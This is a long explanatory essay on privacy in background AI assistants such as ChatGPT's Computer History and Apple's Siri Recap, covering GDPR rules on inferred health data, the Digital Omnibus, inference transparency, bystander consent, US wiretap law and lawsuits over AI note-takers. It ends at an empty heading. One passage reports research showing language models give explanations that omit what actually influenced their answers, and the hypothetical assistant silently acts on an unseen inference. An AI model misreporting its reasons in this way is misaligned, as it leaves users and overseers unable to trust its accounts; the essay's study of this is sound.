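Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive data, such as data that reveals a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. For a consumer product, the most obvious exception is explicit consent to a specified purpose.

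An EU court ruling from August 2022, case C-184/20, makes it harder to treat Ana's note as ordinary data. Lithuania required people who received public money to file declarations of interests, which it published online. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* explains that the declarations included information about a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". Readers could often deduce a person's sexual orientation from their partner's name. The court held that Article 9 also covers data that can reveal sensitive information indirectly.

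Ana's note about the scan seems to fit that description. In a 2024 case about online pharmacies, the court also treated customers' orders as health data, even though the medicines were only probably for the customers themselves. An assistant's guess that Ana is ill may therefore get the same protection as a diagnosis.

Lawyers disagree about how much the 2022 ruling changed. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* describes it as a broad interpretation, while Addleshaw Goddard's *CJEU issue decision on special category data* presents it as more a restatement of existing law than a major shift. The broadest reading would make a great deal of ordinary office data sensitive, since almost any diary reveals something about its owner's health or religion to someone who looks hard enough. Regulators may therefore concentrate on companies that actually draw such conclusions, as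 an assistant does when it writes "probably has a medical scan on Thursday" into a memory file.

To get explicit consent in advance, a company could warn Ana during setup that the assistant may infer facts about her health and ask her to agree to that separately. She would then know what kind of inference to expect without seeing a list of particular ones, much as she would with Tom. This might satisfy Article 9 if the company also stated a clear purpose, such as answering her own questions. A general purpose such as "making the assistant more helpful" would be much harder to defend as specific.

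### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is revising these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. One of its aims was to "limit consent fatigue", according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission wanted to let people set their tracking preference once, for instance in a browser, and to require websites to respect it.

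The Council, which represents the member states, dropped the browser signal from its text in June 2026 and agreed its negotiating position without it on 21 October. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026) attributes a central role in the removal to Google. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that France and Germany had opposed the Commission's idea because they feared it would harm the European economy.

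The Council would keep Article 5(3) in the ePrivacy Directive with a longer list of exceptions. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), these include security, some audience measurement, and a service the user has expressly requested, together with its functions. Under that last exception, if continuous logging counted as a function of the requested service, the maker of a background assistant wouldn't need the user's consent under Article 5(3) for each use of the log.

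The Council's text would also allow companies to rely on legitimate interest when they develop or operate AI systems with personal data. They would still have to weigh that interest against the harm to people, and people could object. The text has a narrower exception for sensitive data that ends up in training material by accident, which companies would have to delete where possible. This exception would probably not cover the scan, because a memory that exists to help Ana isn't data left in training material by accident.

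Under another change, KIberblick reports, a company would have to wait at least four months after a refusal before asking again for the same purpose. This would spare people repeated cookie banners, but it could interfere with runtime permissions. If the rule applied to assistants and Ana refused to let hers take notes on the doctor's call, the company might have to wait until March to ask about a client's call. That would depend largely on whether regulators treated each conversation as a separate purpose.

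None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. In *Ranking* (2026), the privacy group noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament have proposed to the GDPR and ePrivacy rules. Under the Council's text, member states would have 24 months to put the new Article 5(3) into national law, so Ana shouldn't expect it to apply everywhere before 2029.

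### Features held back from Europe

Siri Recap and Live Rewind won't be available in the EU at first, and Apple gives no reason in its description of them. Siri AI won't initially be available there on iPhones, iPads or watches either. Microsoft also released Recall later in the European Economic Area than elsewhere, and didn't name a particular law as the reason when it announced the general release in April 2025.

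European consent rules may not explain these delays, because companies also hold products back for other reasons. When Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in June 2024, it blamed uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals. That reason was unrelated to whether users could validly consent, and Apple doesn't give it in its published description of Siri Recap. Translation is a less likely cause, since both watch features launch in English and Ireland, an English-speaking country, is in the EU.

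## What users can see of the inferences made about them

Users can object to an inference only if they find out about it. Background assistants usually show them something, which could be a menu bar icon or a list of stored claims about their health. A company could call either one transparency, but users learn much less from the icon.

Suppose her test results were normal and the scan is routine, but the assistant concludes from her notes that she is seriously ill. A few days later, it suggests postponing a client's deadline. It could disclose four separate things:

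| What the assistant discloses | What Ana might see | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| That capture is on | An icon in the menu bar | Whether it logged anything about the doctor's call |
| What it captured | "Typed 'scan, Thursday' in Notes" | What the software made of those words |
| What it inferred | "Ana is probably seriously ill" | Whether the claim has affected anything |
| Why it acted | "Suggested a later deadline because of your illness" | Whether that was the whole reason |

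A product can show users that it is collecting data without showing them what it does with the data. The orange dot on an iPhone shows that an app is using the microphone, but it looks the same whether the app is saving a voice memo or estimating the speaker's mood.

### The thermostat on the wall

Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001) that a context-aware system must be able to show users what information it has, how it got it and what it is doing in response. Their main reason was that users should stay in control. Software can detect that a manager and her assistant are in the same room, but not whether she trusts him. Only people can judge such things, so they need enough information to decide whether the software should act.

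Bellotti and Edwards compared this with a thermostat. A thermostat displays its target temperature, so someone in a hot room can tell whether the setting is wrong or the air conditioning has broken. If the thermostat were hidden, the system might work just as well technically, but people would have trouble operating it. Similarly, if a client's messages stopped appearing, Ana couldn't tell whether the client had stopped writing or the assistant was holding the messages back because it had inferred that Ana was ill.

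One of the two had taken part in evaluating such a system, the PEPYS research project at Xerox's laboratory in Cambridge. PEPYS recorded people's activities and made inferences about them, often wrongly, without giving them any feedback at the time. She was surprised to learn that it had tracked her movements before she volunteered.

Their essay also criticised a software design by Dey and colleagues that separated applications from the components that sense and interpret context. An application that receives only the conclusion "busy" can't show users what it was based on. Computer History has a similar problem because it keeps memories longer than the events they are based on. After two days, Ana may be able to read the claim that she is ill but not check where it came from.

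### Explaining why

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system's decisions, with different kinds of automatically generated explanation, and then tested how well they understood the system. Explanations of why the system had made a decision improved people's understanding and increased their trust. Explanations of why it had not made a different decision led to weaker understanding, though people still performed adequately.

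A "why" explanation would show Ana that the assistant suggested the deadline because it inferred she was ill. A "why not" explanation would help with the missing messages, since she would not know to ask about a notification that never appeared.

Lim and colleagues could generate explanations directly from the system's decision process, but a language model's account of its own reasons is less dependable. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern.

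A record of the material a model received is better evidence of what influenced its answer than an explanation the model writes afterwards. ChatGPT shows a partial record, called Sources, below some answers. It can list the past chats, saved memories, files or emails that contributed to an answer, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that it "may not show every factor". Even a complete list wouldn't show how much each item affected the answer.

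### Whether people notice the indicator

Many people miss even a disclosure as simple as an indicator light. Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, in *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), had 98 people read, write, play a game or watch a video on a laptop. During the task, the webcam recorded for ten seconds and its blue light came on. Afterwards, 28% mentioned the light or the camera when asked whether anything unexpected had happened, and 45% selected the light from a list of possible events. When the participants filled in a paper questionnaire in front of the same laptop, only 5% noticed the light, even with the list.

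In a second experiment with 81 people, a large red camera symbol also flashed across the screen for some of them. With the list, 93% of this group reported noticing an indicator during the computer task, compared with 41% of those who had only the light. During the paper task, the figures were 59% and 5%. But only 25% of the people who had the symbol during the computer task reported that the webcam had started recording, compared with 38% of those who had only the light, a difference that could have been due to chance. Some remembered only red arrows or shapes.

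Sound may not solve the problem either. In *Aware* (2016), only 18% of participants correctly noticed a camera shutter sound while browsing the web.

Familiar symbols can also mislead people. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, reports that one participant guessed the microphone dot was about wifi and another associated it with an availability status like the one in Microsoft Teams. These participants may have had more difficulty than most users, but a small coloured dot offers any user few clues to its meaning.

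A background assistant's icon stays visible for much longer than ten seconds, so Ana has more time to notice it, but it looks the same whether she is editing a tax report or typing a note about her scan. In *My Privacy for their Security* (2022), a study of workplace security software, most of the 22 participants liked the visibility that such indicators gave them, but at least half wanted to change where or how often the indicators appeared.

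### Reading the inferences

Few people have seen a full list of what a model can infer about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed such lists to 18 regular ChatGPT users. The researchers adapted the General User Model to draw inferences from each person's exported chats, and linked each inference to the messages behind it. Participants rated 215 inferences, about half of which they chose themselves. The software selected the others because it had classified them as especially sensitive.

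The 18 participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5. Most were more curious than upset, but 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Surprise accounted for much of the discomfort. Comfort averaged 3.17 for inferences people found intrusive but expected, and 1.74 for those they found both intrusive and surprising. One participant said "Oh, my God, it knows" in response to an inference that she might be socially isolated. She didn't dispute it, but she hadn't expected the software to infer this from her chats.

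Accurate inferences can therefore make an assistant more unsettling. If Ana really were ill and the assistant began suggesting lighter days without explanation, she might wonder what else it had inferred about her. Showing her the evidence might not reassure her, since some participants in this study were uneasy even though they could trace each inference to its source. An advance warning could reduce the surprise, though the researchers didn't test one.

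People don't always mind adaptation they can't inspect. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant that learns from simple feedback by adjusting a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The 34 participants reported more trust and comfort as the assistant adapted over several sessions. But they were responding to scenarios, and the assistant was learning preferences such as when to speak and how much detail to give. Ana might let an assistant learn that she likes short messages but not want it to infer her state of health in the same way.

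### From a list of memories to a summary

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users and found that the system had created 96% of them without users asking it to. About half contained psychological insights about the user, and 84% were directly grounded in what users had said.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found a similar pattern among 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over 95% of memory entries followed messages with no recognisable request to remember something, though the researchers searched for phrases such as "remember this" and could have missed unusual wording. They also found that ChatGPT tended to record temporary symptoms as lasting diagnostic traits, much as Ana's assistant inferred an illness from a routine scan.

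Both studies examined individual entries. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a system that continually rewrites ChatGPT's memory in the background, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that users review this memory through a summary. The change helps because old memories used to go stale. The new system can update a record that someone is going to Singapore in July to show that they went, and it could likewise stop treating Ana's scan as upcoming.

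But a summary is harder to check than a list. OpenAI acknowledges that the summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it or derived from sources that ChatGPT doesn't display individually. So Ana could read the whole page, find nothing about an illness and still not know whether ChatGPT would use the claim. Some users can switch back to the older list.

### Deleting a record and correcting an inference

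If Ana finds the claim, she may need to take several steps to remove it. The first three rows of the table follow OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's memory, and the last row covers the separate files that Computer History keeps on her Mac.

| What Ana does | What changes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original source |
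| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using that memory to personalise answers | Mentions in past chats, and a log for up to 30 days |
| Deletes the chat that produced a memory | The chat disappears | The saved memory |
| Deletes a Computer History memory file | ChatGPT can't draw on that file again | Other files, and chats in which ChatGPT has already used it |

Even if Ana deletes the file from her Mac, its conclusion about the illness could remain in her ChatGPT account (last row). If ChatGPT has already used the file to mention the illness in an answer, that chat could become a source for ChatGPT's own memory.

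Deleting the claim also leaves the evidence for it in place. Her note about the scan is still in her notes application, and another memory file may record that the clinic called. An assistant that combines the two again could reach the same conclusion.

To correct the inference, Ana has to give the assistant information that changes its conclusion, such as "The scan is routine and my results were normal". The assistant then has a reason not to infer the illness again. It should also revise anything it derived from the mistake, such as a claim that she needs a lighter workload. But the correction gives it more accurate medical information than it had before, though she may have wanted it to know nothing about her health.

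Products differ in how they let users fix a wrong inference. ChatGPT's memory summary lets users type a correction. With Chronicle, users could delete a memory file or remove information from it, but OpenAI told them not to add new information by hand. Under that rule, Ana could have deleted "ill" but wasn't supposed to replace it with "routine".

Users have nothing to correct when an inference is accurate. Some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants were content for such an inference to exist but wanted to restrict who could use it. Participants' average comfort rating was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI company used an inference to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it and 2.34 when outside tools used it to act for them.

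Restrictions can also keep information in the part of someone's life where it is useful. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults who used AI assistants. Memory spared them from explaining their needs repeatedly, but information about their disabilities also appeared where it didn't belong. One of the researchers, who is disabled, had seen an assistant put a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails. Participants wanted to control where an assistant could use information, how long it kept it and who could see it. Four of the eight who discussed switches for individual statements rejected them.

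ChatGPT's project-only memory, for example, keeps a project's conversations separate from the rest. With a similar limit, Ana's assistant could use the scan when she asks about her own appointments but not when she writes to clients.

None of these remedies necessarily changes behaviour the assistant has already learned. If Ana turned down several offers of help while she was waiting for her results, an assistant like the one Xuan and colleagues built might become quieter without any record of the reason in a memory file. She could read and edit Coco's written rules but not its extra weights. A reset could remove the learned behaviour, but it could also remove the preferences she wanted the assistant to keep.

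### Disclosure without constant interruptions

Disclosing everything could defeat the purpose of unobtrusive help. If Computer History produced memory files at the rate MacStories observed, Ana would need over two hours to read a working day's files, even at 240 words a minute. If the assistant also explained each notification it held back, the explanations would interrupt her.

Many people wouldn't read the explanations anyway. *Are Explanations Always Important?* (2012) reports interviews with 21 people about "low-cost" intelligent systems. The interviewees generally expected explanations to be more trouble than they were worth, and could sometimes understand a system without them. These interviews are weaker evidence about an assistant that stores claims about someone's health, because a mistake there could matter much more.

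Bellotti and Edwards anticipated the complaint about constant warnings and proposed that the user's involvement should depend on how uncertain the right action is. If there is slight doubt, the software can act but should make the action easy to correct. If there is significant doubt, it should ask for confirmation, and if there is no real basis for a guess, it should offer choices. They thought Microsoft Word's automatic corrections infuriated people largely because the corrections were hard to stop or undo.

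An assistant could apply the same idea to what it remembers. It could record, without notifying Ana, that she is editing a tax report, and let her view the evidence with one click. Before storing a claim that she is seriously ill, it could ask her privately. In deciding whether to ask, it would have to consider how sensitive the claim is as well as how uncertain, because she might not want a real illness on file even if the assistant were nearly certain of it.

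In *Investigating Intelligibility for Uncertain Context-Aware Applications* (2011), Lim and Dey found that explanations improved people's impressions of an application when its certainty was high, but worsened them when it behaved appropriately while showing low certainty. A company could therefore improve its assistant's reputation by hiding this uncertainty, but users would need to see it to know which inferences to check.

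## People nearby and correspondents who never agreed

Ana can open her assistant's memory files and correct a mistake about herself, but her client can't, even if half of one file is about the client's tax affairs. The client may not know that Ana uses an assistant.

An assistant can seldom infer much about a social setting without processing other people's words or faces. Software has to process what Ana's clients say and write to summarise her calls or answer questions about her inbox. Camera glasses capture whoever is in front of them. Holding back notifications during a conversation requires less information, because software can detect that people are talking without transcribing what they say.

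When Ana turned the assistant on, she accepted some loss of privacy in exchange for help. The client also loses privacy but gets little or no help in return, and was never asked. The client did choose to talk to Ana, knowing that she might remember the conversation, make notes or repeat it to a colleague. People disagree about whether talking to someone also means accepting whatever software that person is running.

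### An afternoon in a café

The most detailed public test of Siri Recap on strangers comes from 404 Media. Cox's watch had summarised a partner's therapy session over the holiday weekend. On the Monday, Cox wore it to a café and chatted with the barista, who did not know that the watch was transcribing the conversation. About ten minutes later, the summary with the tip about the cheap video game appeared on the watch and phone.

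Cox then sat in a corner and typed while the barista talked to other customers, and Recap summarised those conversations too. Besides the detail about the girlfriend's family, the summaries covered people's holiday plans and what a group of friends had done while drunk. They included personal details that Cox "hadn't consciously heard at all". At home, the watch had also picked up parts of a phone call that Cox's partner took in another room.

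One reporter's test of unfinished software can't show how often this happens. But the circumstances were ordinary, since many people sit quietly in cafés wearing a watch.

### What Apple offers the people nearby

Apple lists several measures to protect people near the watch. Recap and Live Rewind don't label speakers, even as "Speaker A" and "Speaker B". Recap favours the conversation most audible to the wearer, and it pauses its summaries of nearby talk when the wearer turns on noise cancellation in AirPods or Beats headphones.

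Leaving out labels gives people only limited anonymity, because a summary can still include any name said aloud, such as one called out by a barista. Cox also knew, without a label, who had found the cheap video game. Leaving out labels better protects a stranger whom the wearer never saw.

The preference for audible conversations helps explain what happened in the café. Apple says Recap will summarise a lecturer in an otherwise quiet room, so the wearer doesn't have to be speaking. A silent customer is much like a student at a lecture, and the barista may be the most audible person in the room. Recap also uses length and clarity of speech to pick out the wearer's own conversations, and a barista chatting clearly to a regular for five minutes would do well on both.

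Live Rewind alerts people nearby when the wearer double-presses the button. The watch plays a chime, even in silent mode or with headphones connected, and shows an animation and a microphone symbol. The chime comes after people have spoken, so it can't help them decide what to say. But a client who recognised it would know that Ana had just retrieved their last few sentences, and could ask her not to save them.

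Fortuna points out that Siri Recap gives people nearby no signal, as does Rijo (2026) in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*. The watch notifies only its wearer when a schedule starts or stops the feature. The age limit also applies only to the wearer, so it does not protect a child talking at the next table.

Makers mostly leave it to users to get other people's agreement. According to Fortuna, Plaud, which sells AI recorders, tells its users to obtain any consent the law requires, and Amazon makes the wearer of its Bee wristband responsible for data about minors. OpenAI asks users to pause Computer History during calls unless the others have agreed. Apple only asks wearers to "consider those around you where conversations might be private or sensitive".

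### Privacy that depends on other people's settings

The EFF objects to this division of responsibility. In *Tech Companies Are Trying to Shift the Entire Concept of Privacy (Again)*, Klosowski (2026) argues that one person's choice of device now forces everyone nearby to become an expert in consumer technology. People in a café would have to know which products can listen, whether and how each signals that it is recording, and which platforms it connects to. Companies meanwhile expect owners to warn others and follow their state's law. Klosowski concludes: "This is not reasonable, nor how consent works in any practical sense." Heer (2026) quotes this passage in a post of the same title.

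People seem to have trouble recognising such devices. ConsumerAffairs' *Most Americans worry about being secretly recorded by smart wearables* (2026) reports a survey in which 72% of Americans worried about camera-equipped wearables secretly recording them in public. Only 20% of adults were very confident that they could recognise smart glasses with cameras. With an Apple Watch, a bystander would need to recognise the device and also know whether Recap is on.

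Klosowski accepts that privacy already depended partly on other people. Ana's client could always have confided in someone indiscreet. But a friend who repeats a secret has to decide to repeat that particular one, whereas a friend's single decision in Recap's settings covers every later conversation, including those with people the friend hasn't met yet. Ana's early click may be weak evidence that she agreed to a note about her own scan, but it is no evidence that her client agreed to anything.

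### The comparison with notes and memory

Defenders reply that people have always remembered conversations and written them down. Em, a privacy writer who dislikes Recap, conceded this to the security journalist Zack Whittaker in *Watch what you say* (2026), but objected that the technology makes note-taking normal everywhere and all the time.

Tsai's *Audio Intelligence* (2026), a collection of reactions to the features, quotes two fuller defences. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, thinks devices that record sound are coming whatever Apple does. He would prefer Apple to set an example with brief summaries before other companies ship devices that keep all the audio. He also likes that Recap runs only on a watch, because a watch has to stay on its wearer's wrist, while someone could hide a phone in a conference room and leave. Wiley Hodges praises Apple for making the features opt-in and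 ruling out audio recordings, but he still finds the features creepy and expects people to start suspecting anyone who wears the watch.

Gruber's point about the wrist is good, but the café test weakens it. Cox was within range of every conversation the watch summarised but did not take part in all of them, and the phone call took place in a different room from him.

Some people also can't rely on notes or memory. *Apple is listening who consented* (2026) describes how liberating the features could be for someone who forgets entire meetings because of poor working memory, or has to ask a colleague to repeat things three times. That doesn't show that these people need summaries of strangers.

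The comparison with memory depends on how much the watch picks up, how accurate it is and how easily someone can search its notes. People forget most café chatter because they never attend to it, whereas Recap can summarise what its wearer ignored. Anyone who talks to the public could also end up in many wearers' notes. Suppose a barista serves 200 customers a day and one in 50 has Recap running. Four customers a day would leave with notes on what the barista said, which makes 1,000 sets of notes in a working year of 250 days.

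A summary written within minutes may well be more accurate than a friend's recollection a month later. But people know that memory is unreliable and make allowances for it, while a typed note with a title looks like a record. Leaving out speaker labels adds a risk for the people described. If one customer tells another about a friend's drunken night, the note may not make clear who was drunk.

The largest difference is that a wearer who keeps the summaries can search them. Recap can delete them within a week, and searching a week of summaries is not much more useful than having a good memory. Once Ana exports them, she can look up everything a client has said about a business partner, or ask a chatbot to find patterns in the whole collection. Cox cites a New York Times report about a man who did something similar. He put his phone face down on the table during dates and uploaded the transcripts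 to Claude.

Apple's comparison with jotted notes is therefore fair for a short summary of Ana's own client call, if she deletes the summary within days, but not for a summary of a conversation she didn't hear, because she couldn't have taken notes on it.

### One-party and all-party consent

Recording law in the United States varies by state, and some states treat phone calls differently from conversations in person. Federal law and most states follow one-party consent, which lets someone record a conversation if they take part in it or if one participant agrees. Bleicher and Landis (2026), in *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply*, note that under federal law one person's consent isn't enough if the purpose of the interception is to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. About a dozen states, including California and New Hampshire, generally require the consent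 of everyone in a private conversation.

If Ana summarised a client's call in a one-party consent state, her own consent would normally be enough, but it might not be if the client were in California. In 2006 California's supreme court applied the state's all-party consent rule to a brokerage that had recorded calls with Californian clients from its office in Georgia.

Cox was not a party to the barista's conversations with other customers in the café, so one-party consent would not have authorised recording them. The customers might still have no claim, because these laws generally protect talk in person only when the speakers can reasonably expect privacy, and people chatting across a counter know that others can hear. A therapy session at home is much easier to call private, so a wearer may run more legal risk recording a partner in the next room than recording customers in a crowded café.

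Wiretap laws usually also require intent. A wearer could plausibly say they never meant to capture the phone call next door, but that becomes harder to say after they have read such summaries for a few days and left the feature on.

### Whether a transcript counts as a recording

Apple defends its features by saying they make no recording. Dr. Drang's *New Apple Watches have ears* (2026) makes the obvious objection: "if there's a transcription, isn't that a type of saving?" A post to the Privacy Forum mailing list, *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic*, adds that all-party consent laws usually cover eavesdropping too, so a wearer might break one without recording anything.

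The wording of the federal Wiretap Act gives this argument some support. The Act defines interception as using a device to acquire the contents of a conversation, and contents include any information about its "substance, purport, or meaning". The definition doesn't mention keeping the audio, and a Recap summary consists almost entirely of the substance of what people said.

In their defence, Apple and its customers could point out that nobody can play back the sound, and a court might decide that nobody acquires a conversation that only a sealed part of a chip has processed. This argument would be stronger for speech the software discards than for speech it summarises, because the wearer reads the contents of the summarised speech. California's section 632 refers to using an "electronic amplifying or recording device", and a wearer could argue that a watch that keeps only text is neither.

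The Wiretap Act also exempts hearing aids that raise hearing to no better than normal. A person with hearing loss might argue that Live Rewind is similar. That argument would be harder to make for Recap, which reported details that Cox had missed while sitting in the same room.

No court has yet decided how these laws apply to either of the watch features, and regulators have only begun to examine them. On 7 December, Cox (2026) reported in *State Attorneys General Are Looking Into Apple Watch's Always Listening AI Features* that the data privacy unit of New Hampshire's justice department was "actively reviewing this matter" and had contacted Apple. The department has not accused Apple of breaking the law. The Illinois attorney general's office invited affected consumers to file complaints, and California's did not reply. A director at the consumer group Public Citizen also brought up the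 features at a meeting of about 80 state lawmakers and staff.

### Lawsuits over AI note-takers

Cases about meeting software are further along. Otter.ai makes a bot that joins online meetings and transcribes them, and the plaintiffs say it did so without every participant's consent. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) reports that on 13 August 2026 a federal judge in San Jose let their main claims go ahead under the federal wiretap law, California's privacy act and Illinois's biometric privacy law. The judge found that they had plausibly alleged an injury from having their conversations recorded, transcribed and kept. Several plaintiffs had not adequately alleged a reasonable expectation of privacy, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

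This ruling only allows the claims to proceed. Otter could still win by showing, for example, that participants knew about the bot and stayed in the meeting.

The table shows the status of four other disputes. It is based on Bleicher and Landis and, for Fireflies.ai, on Barnes & Thornburg's *What the Granola Class Action Means for Companies*.

| Product | The plaintiffs' complaint | Status |
|---|---|---|
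| Granola | It transcribes meetings from the user's own microphone and speakers, with no visible bot | Before a federal court in California |
| Fireflies.ai | It collects biometric voice data from people in meetings | Suits pending in Illinois; no ruling on the merits |
| SoundHound | Its voice agent took a restaurant order and kept the data to improve its AI; the caller heard only that the call "will be recorded" | Before a California state court |
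| Google Gemini | It had access to private messages in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default | Dismissed in July 2026 for lack of concrete harm; plaintiffs have amended the complaint |

Granola is the closest of these to Siri Recap because other participants may have no way to notice it. It offers notices such as a message in the meeting chat, but the user has to turn them on. The complaint also alleges that Granola trains its models on anonymised meeting data by default on some plans. Participants without an account can't opt out.

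The Gemini case matters most to correspondents. The court held that the plaintiffs couldn't seek an order against the features, partly because they could turn the features off themselves. Ana's client can't turn off a feature in Ana's account, so that reasoning wouldn't apply to a client who sued over messages sent to Ana.

Much of this litigation depends on whether the company behind the software is a third party to the conversation or just the supplier of a tool, like the maker of a tape recorder. In 2025 a federal court treated ConverseNow, whose software takes phone orders for Domino's, as a potential third party because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that the company used callers' data to improve its own services (Wilson Sonsini, *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider*, 2025). In another case, described by Charfoos, Reed and Chaskes in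 *AI Transcription Tools* (2026), the mere ability to use the data was enough. Holland & Knight (2026) found early rulings for both plaintiffs and defendants, and no bright-line rule.

Apple's privacy design could help the company under that test. If Apple can't read the conversations, it can't use them for its own purposes, which makes it look more like the maker of a tape recorder. The wearer would then face the most legal risk. AppleInsider's *Apple Watch owners face a legal gray area when using Audio Intelligence* (2026) similarly puts the burden of complying with wiretap laws on owners. Dr. Drang suggested that Apple should cover its customers' legal bills, since it encourages them to use the feature.

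Lawsuits over accidental recordings by voice assistants have mostly ended in settlements, which leave the legal questions open. Apple agreed to pay $95 million over claims that Siri had switched itself on and recorded private conversations, according to The Tech-Savvy Lawyer's *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement*. Google agreed in January 2026 to pay $68 million over similar claims about its assistant. Both companies denied wrongdoing. The Apple settlement covered people who had owned or bought a device with Siri, so a guest who owned none could not claim a share, even if the host's phone had recorded them.

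### Asking, signalling and filtering

Asking aloud works well when people have planned to talk. Ana could tell her client at the start of the call that her assistant takes notes, and turn it off if the client objects. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* recommends spoken scripts, notices in calendar invitations, on-screen banners and asking each participant in turn, with a procedure for people who join late or change their minds. Some note-takers also let every participant pause or stop the transcription, according to Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A*. Charfoos and colleagues note that a court in California may infer consent from adequate notice, so even a simple announcement can have legal force there.

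Seeking consent from people nearby works badly among friends and hardly at all among strangers. *Apple is listening who consented* imagines six friends at a pub table, one of whom wears the watch, and doubts that many people would have the confidence to ask the wearer to turn it off. Their silence would be poor evidence of agreement. In the café, Cox would have had to interrupt each of the barista's conversations to ask about a feature that was supposed to ignore them.

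Apple could add a chime to Recap, as it has for Live Rewind. To be useful, the chime would have to sound again whenever someone new began talking, and in a room full of watches people would soon learn to ignore it. The experiments with webcam lights and shutter sounds also found that people are poor at noticing such signals. A light that stayed on while Recap was running would be less annoying and would let a wary client check, though it would help only people who knew what it meant. The EFF has similarly pointed out that makers design smart glasses to look like ordinary ones, which weakens the common argument that phones have cameras too.

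Excluding places protects people who always talk in the same place. If Cox had set Recap never to run at home, it would have missed the therapy session and the phone call but not the café. The wearer decides which places to exclude, and a therapist or café owner can't do it for them. Apple could switch Recap off by default in clinics and places of worship, and let wearers override this for their own appointments. Ana's office would still be a problem, because she talks to clients and takes her doctor's calls at the same desk.

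A filter that recognised the wearer's voice would have made the most difference to the strangers in the café, because it should have dropped the barista's conversations with other customers. It would also suit the law better, because wearers would be parties to nearly every conversation in their summaries and one-party consent would usually cover them. In states like California, they would still need everyone's agreement.

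The filter would have to process strangers' voices to reject them, which might raise questions under biometric privacy laws like the one in Illinois. It also would not protect the person the wearer is talking to. To do that, software could keep only what the wearer says. If Ana ended the call by repeating what she had promised to do, the note would contain her promises without the client's words, and the client would hear exactly what she was keeping.

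## Assistants supplied or controlled by an employer

A client who dislikes Ana's assistant can find another accountant, but Ana has fewer options if her employer wants her to use an assistant, because her manager decides her pay.

An assistant could help people most at work. But the record it uses to find an employee's spreadsheet from yesterday also contains the time she opened the file, how long she spent on it and when she stopped typing. Her employer could measure how fast she works from that record alone.

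Counting only keyboard and mouse input would be a poor measure of work. Suppose Ana spends 270 minutes of an eight-hour day typing or clicking, 150 talking to clients and 60 on breaks. The program would rate her active for 56% of the day, although she worked for 88% of it. A colleague who took no calls and spent 400 minutes at the keyboard would score 83%, so Ana would look much lazier despite working 20 minutes longer.

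Even the privacy controls can reveal information about an employee. If Ana pauses the assistant when her doctor calls, the record has a gap in the middle of the morning, and a manager who could see it might ask what she was doing.

### What the employer gains

The firm pays for the time Ana spends explaining her work to a computer, so it benefits if she has less to explain. It could also benefit when she hands work over. If Ana goes on leave halfway through a tax return, a colleague has to work out which spreadsheet she used and what the client still owes her. With Computer History, she could ask ChatGPT to draft a handover note from her memories. But if she fell ill without warning, the firm could only get the same note by accessing her memories without her.

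Security is probably the employer's best argument. Employees whose firm gives them no assistant may use their own, and OpenAI may train its models on chats in a personal account, depending on the settings. According to OpenAI's *Managing data, sharing, and privacy in ChatGPT Business*, the company excludes business customers' data from training by default. *Dear diary*, a guide to Computer History from the security company Kaspersky, recommends that people bound by professional confidentiality limit the feature or turn it off. An employer can make that decision for a whole department, which also protects clients.

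### Two permissions for Computer History

On company accounts, Computer History needs permission from both an Enterprise administrator, who can grant access by role, and each member, who then chooses whether to opt in, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026).

Requiring an administrator's permission lets the firm keep the feature away from staff with the most confidential files. Ana must also give permission, so the firm can't start logging her keystrokes through Computer History just by changing a company setting. Both requirements offer real protection, and a lot of workplace software gives employees no choice.

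But the design can't show why Ana opted in. If everyone else on her team has turned on the assistant and her manager keeps asking when she will, she may opt in because of the pressure, and her click would look the same as an enthusiast's. She might also worry that refusing would make her slower than colleagues who use it, especially if the assistant works well.

ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that OpenAI's service terms require the customer organisation to obtain any consents needed from its users. Ana's consent is therefore collected by her employer, which can also promote or dismiss her.

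Opting in also doesn't limit what the employer may do later. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that in May 2026 OpenAI changed its enterprise privacy terms to state that administrators can view, export and delete users' conversations and decide how long to keep them. The earlier terms had said that only users could view their conversations, and employees had no vote on the change.

### What administrators can see

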